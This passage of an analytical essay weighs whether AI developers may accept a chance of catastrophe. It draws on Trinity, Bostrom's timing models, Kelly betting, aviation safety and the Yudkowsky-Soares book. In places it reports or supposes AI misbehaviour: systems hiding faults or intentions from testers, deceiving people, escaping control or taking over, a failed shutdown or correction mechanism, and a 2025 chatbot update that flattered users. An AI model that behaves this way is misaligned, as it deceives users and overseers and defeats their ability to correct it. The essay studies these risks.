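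But the physicists worked on the problem until they believed that the air could not ignite. They accepted the remaining doubt; they didn't decide that the bomb was important enough to justify a substantial risk. Bethe would have said they accepted no risk at all. If Buck's account is right, Compton would have stopped the project over a chance slightly above three in a million. Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times that limit, and an estimate of 10% is more than 30,000 times.

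Trinity is a precedent for going ahead once a calculation from well-tested theory has ruled out nearly all of the risk. An AI developer could fairly cite it after showing, from a theory that outsiders can check, that a new system could not escape human control. Until then, the developer's position is closer to Oppenheimer's when he took the train to Michigan, because he knew a catastrophe might be possible and did not yet have a calculation he could rely on.

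## Weighing a chance of catastrophe against the benefits

The Trinity physicists went ahead only after ruling out nearly all the risk of catastrophe. AI developers can't do that yet, so anyone who wants them to continue has to argue that the benefits are worth a real chance of catastrophe. This argument is stronger than many critics acknowledge. A philosopher and an economist have calculated that it could justify a risk of anywhere from zero to 97%, depending on a few assumptions.

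### Comparing a risk with the alternative

Someone who is afraid of flying and drives instead takes a larger risk over the same distance. A country that refuses to build a reactor still needs electricity and may burn coal to get it. These alternatives are dangerous too, so it makes sense to compare the risky option with whatever people would do otherwise.

It helps to write this down as a rule. Let *A* be the value of the alternative and *B* the value of the risky option if it goes well, and count death as zero. If *p* is the chance of disaster, the risky option is better on average when

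(1 − *p*) × *B* > *A*, which means *p* < 1 − *A*/*B*

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. A survivor of Russian roulette gains nothing, so *A* equals *B* and the break-even risk is zero. Häggström's taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping the rising drawbridge, at a 1% risk. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, saving five minutes is worth a risk of about 1 in 4 million, so the driver's risk is about 40,000 times too high.

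The alternative to a dangerous project can change while people are still working on it. Compton and his colleagues feared a German bomb, which made such a project look reasonable in 1942, though Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. But that threat ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test. An AI company that justifies its risks by pointing to a less careful rival should check now and then that the rival really is less careful.

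### Nuclear power and the cost of refusing it

In his 2023 essay *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson says he thinks constantly about the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They were sure they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his view, they burdened the industry with bureaucracy and kept raising its costs, which forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause today's climate crisis. He takes this as a warning to people who feel equally sure that stopping AI is the safe choice.

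There is good evidence for the first part of his premise, that nuclear power was safer than what replaced it. According to figures compiled by Our World in Data, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution. Gas causes about 3, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The coal figure comes from older European data, and plants with modern filters cause fewer deaths, but the figure also leaves out the effects of climate change.

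A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. A coal plant with the same output would kill about 200 people a year, at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. Reactors have had roughly one severe accident per 5,000 years of operation, so each accident would have to kill about a million people for nuclear power to be as deadly as coal. Mainstream estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll range from a few thousand to tens of thousands of deaths.

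The second part, that the activists were to blame, is harder to establish. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, partly because construction ran over budget, interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that many activists must have thought oil was about to run out anyway. The industry also achieved its low death rate under strict rules, some of which its opponents had demanded, and might not have done as well under lighter regulation.

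The history shows that refusing a technology can kill people too, and that hardly anyone holds the opponents responsible for those deaths. The same could be true of AI. But while analysts can count deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and nuclear power, nobody has comparable figures for worlds with and without superintelligence. Aaronson partly concedes this. He jokes that the anti-nuclear activists may have saved civilisation after all, if global warming is all that prevents another ice age. He also says he distrusts everyone's detailed predictions about AI, whether hopeful or bleak, and that distrust should extend to predictions of the benefits.

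### The Faust parameter

Aaronson's limit of 2% comes from the same essay, where he calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". By the break-even rule, anyone who shares his limit values the answers to humanity's greatest questions at about 2% of everything else humanity has to look forward to. His examples include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the true quantum theory of gravity and an explanation of what came before the Big Bang. Many people would accept only a much smaller risk for those answers, though 2% might be reasonable for a cure for every disease.

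Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In a follow-up, he explained that he had never said so, but then put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at around 2% too. He put the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at about the same or perhaps higher. Even before AI, he thought the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century from other causes, such as nuclear war or climate change, was far higher than 2%.

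This is a separate argument, and probably a better one. If AI is as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, it adds no risk overall, and people get the cures and the proofs without added danger. But both of Aaronson's figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends on the small difference between them. One of the first commenters on the original essay thought nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below 30%. If that is right, Aaronson would have to oppose AI under his own limit.

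Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He says developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a system.

### Surgery in place of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case for accepting a high risk. He had spent much of his career warning about human extinction, including from AI. He argues that building superintelligence is better compared to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than to Russian roulette, the comparison some writers use. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will do so fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure both.

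His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance of extinction below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

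The model is most persuasive when it assumes modest gains in lifespan. In the model, an average gain of four and a half years would justify a 10% risk, and a gain of ten months would justify Aaronson's 2%. Ordinary medicine has achieved gains of that size within living memory, so readers can find the model troubling without believing that people will live 1,400 years.

When a reader objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that such a high risk is acceptable. It shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any lower risk. The simple model leaves out, among other things, how people value years in the distant future and how willing they are to gamble with the years they already have.

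Both omissions affect the break-even risk. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, which is Bostrom's middle setting, his formula makes a life expectancy of 40 years worth about 18 years lived now, and one of 1,400 years worth only about 33. The break-even risk then drops from 97% to 44%, because most of the original figure came from centuries to which a moderately impatient person gives little weight. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%.

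Bostrom also notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. In the simple model, that is a fair bet. He allows for caution by assuming that extra years gradually lose value, at a rate typical of studies in health economics. The adjustment is rather mild. Someone with these preferences would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, close to the 50% chance he says most people would refuse.

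### Launching now, later or never

Bostrom's second model allows for delaying AI, much as a patient can often wait for a better surgeon. In the model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting also carries a risk, because a person who can expect to live another 40 years has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year and missing the benefits.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting for a year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. It also means that 2.5% of people die before the launch, half of whom would have survived it, so the cost is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and the gain shrinks until it only matches the cost. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

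(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In this example, that point comes at about 19%, after nine years.

The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

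| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less each year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are mildly averse to risk | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

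The speed of safety work matters much more than the fairly small changes from row to row. If safety work halved the risk every year, it would be best to launch once the risk had fallen to about 3%. If it achieved nothing, there would be no point in waiting, and launching at once would raise life expectancy even at a risk of 95%. Häggström singles out that last result in *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom. It holds in the model only if safety work is completely useless and people don't discount the future. If safety work reduced the risk by just 0.1% a year, the best choice starting from 95% would be to wait 17 years.

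Nobody knows how fast safety work reduces the risk, because researchers can't measure the risk itself. A developer could therefore justify almost any launch date by assuming a convenient rate of risk reduction.

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing there, typically for months or a few years, before full deployment. In one version of the model, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. He chose these rates to illustrate the idea, and the advice depends on them. If a capable system could hide its faults from the people testing it, the rapid early progress might not happen.

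He also says a pause could backfire by coming too early, pushing research into less careful countries, or becoming permanent. These worries are reasonable, but one could list as many ways in which hurrying could backfire.

### Accepting risk for wealth

AI companies promise prosperity as well as medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) worked out how much risk prosperity would justify. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI makes people about 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and society chooses how many years to use it. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

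As people get richer, extra money adds less to their lives, while the lives they could lose become more valuable to them. They should stop taking the risk when one more year of growth is no longer worth the danger. In the model, this happens when the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10%/1%, or 10. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. So it makes sense to start, and to continue until the ratio reaches 10.

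How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At higher coefficients, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
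|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. For comparison, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that American output per person doubled over the past 40 years. But the gamble raises average well-being by only about 12%, with extinction counted as zero. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio at which to stop falls to 5. Americans are already past that point, so they should not use the AI at all, whichever coefficient is right. The choice between 40 years of AI and none therefore depends on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, which no survey of experts could settle.

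With a coefficient of 2 or more, no amount of wealth justifies a large risk, because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers for a coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth would make life only about a sixth better than it is for an average American today, so a single gamble on infinite wealth would break even at a risk of about 14%.

Jones makes an exception for AI that also lowers death rates. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does, and they can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would take away. He concludes that such gains can make large risks acceptable even to cautious people. His results are therefore compatible with Bostrom's, and differ mainly in the kind of benefit considered. A company that expects its AI mainly to make people richer cannot justify to cautious people a risk of more than a few per cent. To justify more, it would have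 to show that superintelligence would greatly extend life and that safer AI tools could not provide much of the same benefit.

The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra income benefits them more. By that reasoning, wealthy AI company executives should be among the most cautious people, unless they expect an unusually large share of the gains.

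### One operation for eight billion patients

A heart patient can decide whether to have an operation without deciding for other patients. Superintelligence would affect everyone at once, and people would disagree about when to develop it, even if they were all perfectly selfish and well informed.

Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and his formula gives the size of the difference. The table again assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and varies only the yearly danger people face without superintelligence. The last row replaces the danger of an individual's death with that of human extinction from other causes, set at an illustrative 0.1% a year, and assumes that a successful launch would end that danger.

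| Who or what the decision protects | Yearly danger without superintelligence | Launch when the AI risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| A person with 8 years left | 12.5% | 54% |
| A person with 40 years left | 2.5% | 19% |
| A child with 70 years left | 1.4% | 11% |
| Anyone, if ordinary medicine gave them 200 years | 0.5% | 4% |
| The survival of humanity | 0.1% | 1% |

If the risk were 50%, the person with 8 years left should want to launch today, while the child should want to wait 14 years. Bostrom points out that if society gives extra weight to people who are badly off, the best launch date is probably earlier. Others might give extra weight to children, who have lived the least and could lose the most.

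The fourth row shows that the result depends heavily on what would happen without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing made without it could justify a much longer wait. He estimates that if such a breakthrough cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, no more people would die of ageing during a 50-year wait than would die of it in under ten years at today's rate. People who want to delay superintelligence therefore have good reason to support medical research, including research that uses today's AI.

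### Whether future people count

The last row of the table differs most from Bostrom's own results. He deliberately counts only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. From that viewpoint, extinction is terrible because about eight billion people die, not because nobody comes after them. The surgery comparison also leaves out future generations. A patient who dies on the operating table usually leaves a family and a society behind, and old age has never threatened humanity's survival even though it kills every individual.

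Bostrom says in a footnote to the paper that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. His model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years of life. Most people would call the second monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the human future should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no one alive. Bostrom has replied that killing people on purpose may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. That is a fair point, but it relies on a moral distinction that his model doesn't include.

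Counting future people greatly increases the expected deaths from a given risk of extinction. Häggström cites an older, conservative estimate by Bostrom that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future people. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 10 billion expected deaths, compared with 8,000 if only living people count. About 62 million people die each year, so a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 160 million. In Bostrom's model, the reduction has to be about two percentage points.

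Few people would want to base a policy on the larger number alone. Häggström himself warns that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast populations leads to absurd conclusions, and he now regards arguments about the far future as a detour, since AI might kill everyone alive today. But someone can think human extinction would be worse than eight billion separate deaths without accepting the figure of 10¹⁶. Giving the future even moderate weight lowers the acceptable risk towards the bottom of the table.

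Even then, refusing superintelligence forever is not obviously right. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity would eventually go extinct from one of them, and a superintelligence might prevent that. In the last row of the table, a launch is still acceptable at a risk of about 1%, roughly 3,000 times Compton's limit. There is still a case for accepting some risk, but no longer for accepting anything close to 19%, let alone 97%.

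### What people would actually choose

In his reply, Häggström accuses Bostrom of writing the paper so that, if critics call it reckless, he can say he was only exploring one viewpoint. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom states the limits of his analysis at the beginning and again at the end, where he says it does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also sums up the paper's practical message as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and policymakers are more likely to remember that than the limits.

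Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects that an average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom cites a relevant 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom takes this to show that old people value staying alive. It also counts against the assumption that life after a launch would be worth twice as much. Excellent health was worth at most about 9% extra to most of these patients, though superintelligence might offer much more than health.

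Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence.

His own taxi example also has a weakness. He thinks an AI company should be more careful than the driver because the odds are unknown, the stakes are larger and the company lacks permission. The first and third reasons seem right. The second is less clear, because the break-even risk depends on the ratio between possible benefits and possible losses, and with AI both are larger. The prize in the taxi example is only five minutes, which would make almost any gamble look insane.

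Suppose instead that one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. Waiting for the bridge would raise his chance of dying by 5 percentage points, while jumping the canal carries a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. The expected deaths are 0.05 for waiting and 0.04 for jumping, so jumping is slightly better on average, although the other three people gain nothing from it. Many passengers might agree to it for a relative. Bostrom would add that everyone in the car is dying, only more slowly, and would be cured on the other side. But the driver would still have to ask the passengers, and he would need good evidence that the hospital could cure them and that the chance of a crash was 1%.

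## Losses that can be survived and losses that cannot

A break-even calculation averages a gamble's good and bad outcomes. That works best for people who gamble often and survive their losses. An airline that loses an aircraft still has the rest of its fleet. Even the Chernobyl power station kept running after the explosion in 1986, and its last reactor closed in 2000. Human extinction would leave nobody to repair the damage or try again, and critics of the rocket comparison rely heavily on this difference.

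### Kelly's rule for repeated bets

In 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responded to Aaronson's warning about the activists who fought nuclear power. He agreed that they had done great harm, but used a rule from gambling to argue that AI was a different kind of bet.

The rule comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while other people are still betting. The wire is noisy, so some tips are wrong. Suppose the gambler is right 75% of the time, as in Alexander's version, and bets pay even money, so a $1 stake either earns another dollar or is lost.

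Staking everything each time gives the highest average winnings, because every dollar staked turns into $1.50 on average. But the first wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing left to bet. The chance of surviving five bets is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, and the chance of surviving 50 is about 1 in 1.8 million. A gambler who carried on indefinitely would certainly go broke.

Suppose the gambler instead stakes a fixed share *f* of the money each time. Every win multiplies the money by 1 + *f*, and every loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over a long series, about three-quarters of the bets win. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average growth rate per bet is

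0.75 × log(1 + *f*) + 0.25 × log(1 − *f*)

Growth is fastest when a slightly larger stake would add as much through the wins as it takes away through the losses. This happens when

0.75 / (1 + *f*) = 0.25 / (1 − *f*)

Multiplying out gives 0.75 − 0.75*f* = 0.25 + 0.25*f*, so *f* is 0.5 and the gambler should stake half. Kelly showed that someone who does this will eventually get ahead of anyone staking a different fixed share, and stay ahead.

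The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 50 bets. The typical result assumes that the gambler wins exactly three-quarters of them.

| Share staked each time | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11,500 | $9,600 |
| 50% | $70 million | $690,000 |
| 90% | $117 billion | $9 |
| 100% | $638 billion | Nothing |

The enormous averages in the last two rows come from a tiny number of lucky gamblers. If a gambler stakes more than about 84% of their money on each bet, the money shrinks in the long run even though every bet is favourable.

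### Staking everything on a technology

Alexander's main lesson, more than the exact fraction, is that nobody should bet everything at once, however good the bet. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets. Leaded petrol and thalidomide turned out badly, but society mostly recovered. If the world had expanded nuclear power as fast as possible, it might have had another Chernobyl or two, but he thinks it would still have been far better off. But developing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything.

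He then imagined two worlds. In one, people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. A handful of people probably die in accidents, and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. In the other world, people try ten technologies like AI with the same odds, and a single failure kills everyone. The chance that all ten go well is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

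The even odds make this contrast starker than most people's estimates would. If each technology carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would probably survive all ten, but the chance of extinction would still be 18%. By contrast, a 2% failure rate would hardly affect a world with ten technologies like nuclear power.

Kelly's rule doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence, because it maximises growth over a long series of bets, and launching a superintelligence may be a single decision. Kelly acknowledged that if a game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar every time, since losing it doesn't make his later bets smaller.

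The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the rule for decades. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (reprinted in 2011), he argued that a strategy is not the best one for any finite number of bets just because it almost certainly leaves a gambler richer than others. The rule is best for people who value each doubling of their money equally, and other people should stake more or less. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) defends the rule for investors but accepts these points. In 1,000 simulated runs of 700 favourable bets each, which Ziemba describes, a gambler who followed Kelly's rule finished ahead in 870 runs but lost 98% of the starting money in the worst one.

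The rule also fails when people can't stake less than everything. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Kelly's formula rules out any bet with any chance of losing everything. Taken literally, it would have ruled out the first vaccination, which Alexander concedes had some minute chance of creating a germ that killed everybody. Häggström makes the same point about crossing the street, which could set off a disastrous chain of events, as chance meetings and wrong turns in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Because every action carries some tiny risk to civilisation, people need a limit on acceptable risk that is above zero, and Kelly's formula can't provide one.

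Some of Alexander's readers thought the rule supported AI research. They pointed out that there is no single button marked "AI" and that each new system is a separate bet. Kelly's advice would then be to start small and raise the stakes only while things go well. This seems right for systems whose failures people can survive. But once a system could kill everyone, the stake is everything again, no matter how many small bets came before it.

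Others replied that refusing AI is also a gamble, because humanity's other dangers would remain. If those dangers carry the 0.1% annual risk assumed earlier, 20 years without AI are about as dangerous as one technology with a 2% risk. Alexander partly agrees, and finds it depressing to imagine a world where nobody ever builds AI and people die of something else a century or two later. This reply justifies taking a 2% risk once if doing so ends the other dangers, but it is a much weaker argument for taking that risk again with every new model.

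### How repeated risks add up

If each release carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, and the releases are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Häggström's warning about a 2% limit follows from this formula. At a 2% risk per release, the chance of survival is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35. The table shows how many releases it takes for the chance of survival to fall below 50% at different levels of risk.

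| Risk per release | Survival less likely than not after |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 releases |
| 2% | 35 releases |
| 1% | 69 releases |
| 0.1% | 693 releases |
| 3 in a million (Compton's limit) | about 231,000 releases |

If five companies each released three major models a year, they would release the 35th model in a little over two years. By then humanity would have taken on as much risk as it would in 700 years from other dangers that carried a risk of 0.1% a year.

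The releases are often not independent, however. Two rival models with similar abilities and similar training probably share most of their faults, so the second adds little new risk. Minor updates add even less. In the extreme case, the 2% is uncertainty about a single fact that applies to every model, such as whether a certain training method is safe. The first release then ends in disaster if the method is unsafe, and otherwise every release is safe, so the total risk stays at 2% however many there are.

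The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers' methods have a serious flaw. If they do, each release has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if they don't, there is no danger. The first release then carries a 2% risk, as before. But the total risk over 35 releases is about 19%, not 51%, because each safe release makes it more likely that the flaw does not exist.

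The early releases are reassuring only if they were real tests. A model too weak to kill everyone will not do so even if its training was badly flawed. Thirty safe releases of weak models are therefore weak evidence that a much more capable thirty-first model will be safe.

Repeated independent risks need not make disaster certain if people learn as they go. If the first AI release carries a 2% risk of extinction and each later one is 10% safer than the last, the total risk never exceeds about 18%, even over an endless series. If the risk stays at 2% per release, extinction eventually becomes practically certain. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on whether developers can learn from failures as quickly as aircraft makers did.

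### How aviation learned from crashes

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a commercial air passenger's risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, nearly a fortyfold improvement in half a century. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million flights, compared with one fatal accident in 2023.

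Better engines, radar and flight simulators all made flying safer, but much of the improvement came from investigating crashes. Under international rules, investigators look for causes to prevent another accident, and leave questions of blame to the courts. Their findings go to every airline that flies the same type of aircraft, so airlines learn from their competitors' crashes as well as their own.

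The Comet was the first jet airliner, and two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. The metal split near the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Before the crashes, the manufacturer had tested a section of fuselage that lasted for more than 16,000 cycles. But engineers had already used that section for a strength test, and overloading it had accidentally toughened the metal at its weakest points. The test therefore made the fuselage seem more durable than it was, and engineers found this out only because aircraft crashed.

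Even in aviation, people don't always learn from an accident in time to prevent the next one. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed five months after the first, killing 157 people. Regulators grounded the fleet only after this second crash, and American airlines could not fly it again until the FAA approved the changes 20 months later.

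Rocket makers often cause failures on purpose. While developing the Starship rocket, SpaceX engineers pumped up test tanks until they burst, to find out how much pressure the tanks could take. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three launches and reached orbit on the fourth. The company used what it had learned to build the Falcon 9, which has since flown hundreds of times.

SpaceX can accept losing a rocket only when nobody is on board and the debris falls on empty sea. In January 2025, a Starship broke up and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course. For AI developers, the most attractive part of the rocket comparison is probably that it makes early failures look like a sensible way to reach a reliable product, but even a company that expects failures has to keep them small enough for other people to survive.

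### The case for releasing AI gradually

In a 2023 statement on its plans for advanced AI, OpenAI argued for releasing a series of increasingly capable systems instead of keeping them secret until one was very powerful. It said this would give people and institutions time to adapt and write regulations, and let its own staff learn from real use. The company said it would change this approach significantly if the dangers of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

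The approach worked in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The update had done well in automated tests and trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users complained within days, and OpenAI restored the older version. It later said that it would give such behaviour more weight when deciding whether to release a model. As with the Comet, ordinary use exposed a fault that testing had missed, but this fault did far less harm.

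AI developers also run tests similar to bursting tanks. They hire people to trick models into giving dangerous help, and they train some models to misbehave to see whether their safety methods can detect it. These tests are useful, but they can't give a model a real opportunity to take over the world, whereas a laboratory can put a tank under the same pressure that would burst it in flight.

### The first attempt that matters

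Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built much of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around this problem. They divide the future into two periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can survive their mistakes. In the second, a superintelligence could kill everyone if it tried. Developers can run safe experiments only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second.

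*A Closer Look at Before and After*, in the book's online supplement, compares testing an AI system before it can seize power with testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a trustworthy dictator. You could make Bob mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. But he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so his behaviour would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. A developer could try to convince an AI system that it has a real chance of seizing power, but a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one the developer needs to worry about.

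Their main engineering comparison is with space probes, which nobody can reach once they have left the Earth. Yudkowsky develops it in his 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in 1992. After 11 months of travel, it fell silent three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. NASA had experience with earlier probes, and its engineers understood the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well, but no ground test reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

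Being able to fix mistakes remotely does not fully solve the problem either. Engineers designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one to correct the error. Yudkowsky argues that an AI developer's ability to correct or shut down a system might fail in the same way, through a mistake in the correction mechanism itself.

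The Viking example is also rather encouraging. NASA had never landed on Mars before, and both Viking landers succeeded at the first attempt. Viking 1 had been working for more than six years, on a mission planned to last 90 days, when the faulty update ended it. Having only one try doesn't make failure certain. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right first time, but say this requires strong theories and reliable tools, which AI researchers lack. Their answer is fair, and it means their pessimism depends on how poorly people understand AI as well as on the lack of a second chance.

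### Whether smaller failures give enough warning

The most common reply is that AI developers will get plenty of practice before the attempt that matters. Paul Christiano made this argument in 2022, in an essay quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*. He thought Yudkowsky often confused the claim that the first critical attempt has to work with the claim that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments and ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks, another AI researcher quoted there, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Neither argument is especially optimistic, as Christiano's own warning in September 2026 showed.

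*The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* uses a rocket's first launch to separate the two claims. Engineers can't retry a launch that fails, but they can run as many experiments as they like before it. Yudkowsky agrees that experiments help and says he never claimed otherwise. One of his defenders says the dispute is about whether they help enough, and compares it to an artist who needs to know whether selling her paintings will cover the rent, not just whether it will bring in some money.

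How much developers can learn in advance depends partly on how quickly AI improves. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher retold the story of Bob with many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last, who work as interns, then managers, then perhaps as the mayor of a real town. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected many failures of growing size first. If things still ended badly, people would have "had many shots and missed them all". The researcher also doubted that a safety method would work one day and fail completely after a further 16-hour training run, as happens in the book's scenario.

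The writer Clara Collier makes a related objection in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She argues that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AI system with general human abilities is radically different from those before it. Yudkowsky disagrees, because even gradual change eventually takes developers from failures they can survive to one they can't. He points out that German troops also crossed into France gradually in 1940, and the French still had no time to rebuild their defences. In his view, a system able to take over would face a different situation from every earlier system, even if it was only a small improvement on the last one.

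Both sides have a point, and how quickly faults are corrected may matter more than whether progress is smooth. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared the problem to steering a vehicle, which stays on the road if the driver corrects it faster than it drifts. After the Comet crashes, engineers took about four years to return a redesigned aircraft to airline service, and nobody built a much faster jet out of the same faulty parts in the meantime. If AI companies release a more capable model every few months, a fault that takes a year to understand will still be there several models later.

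The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book in 2025 and found its arguments weaker than he had expected. One of his main objections was that developers can test AI systems in many different situations. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He wants companies and governments to try many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow progress if AI systems start rapidly improving one another. He asks how anyone can be confident that all this work won't be enough, especially since AI systems with roughly human abilities may help researchers.

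MacAskill's question is a good one, and the space-probe stories don't answer it. They show that careful engineers can fail when they get only one try, but not that AI developers will almost certainly fail. Lawfare's review of the book reaches a similar conclusion and lists what happens before the first superhuman AI system among the questions the book leaves open. But the case for gradual release has a problem even if Yudkowsky is wrong that doom is nearly certain. A 10% chance that the lessons of weaker systems fail to carry over to stronger ones would put AI far outside the risk limits for aircraft and reactors.

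### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

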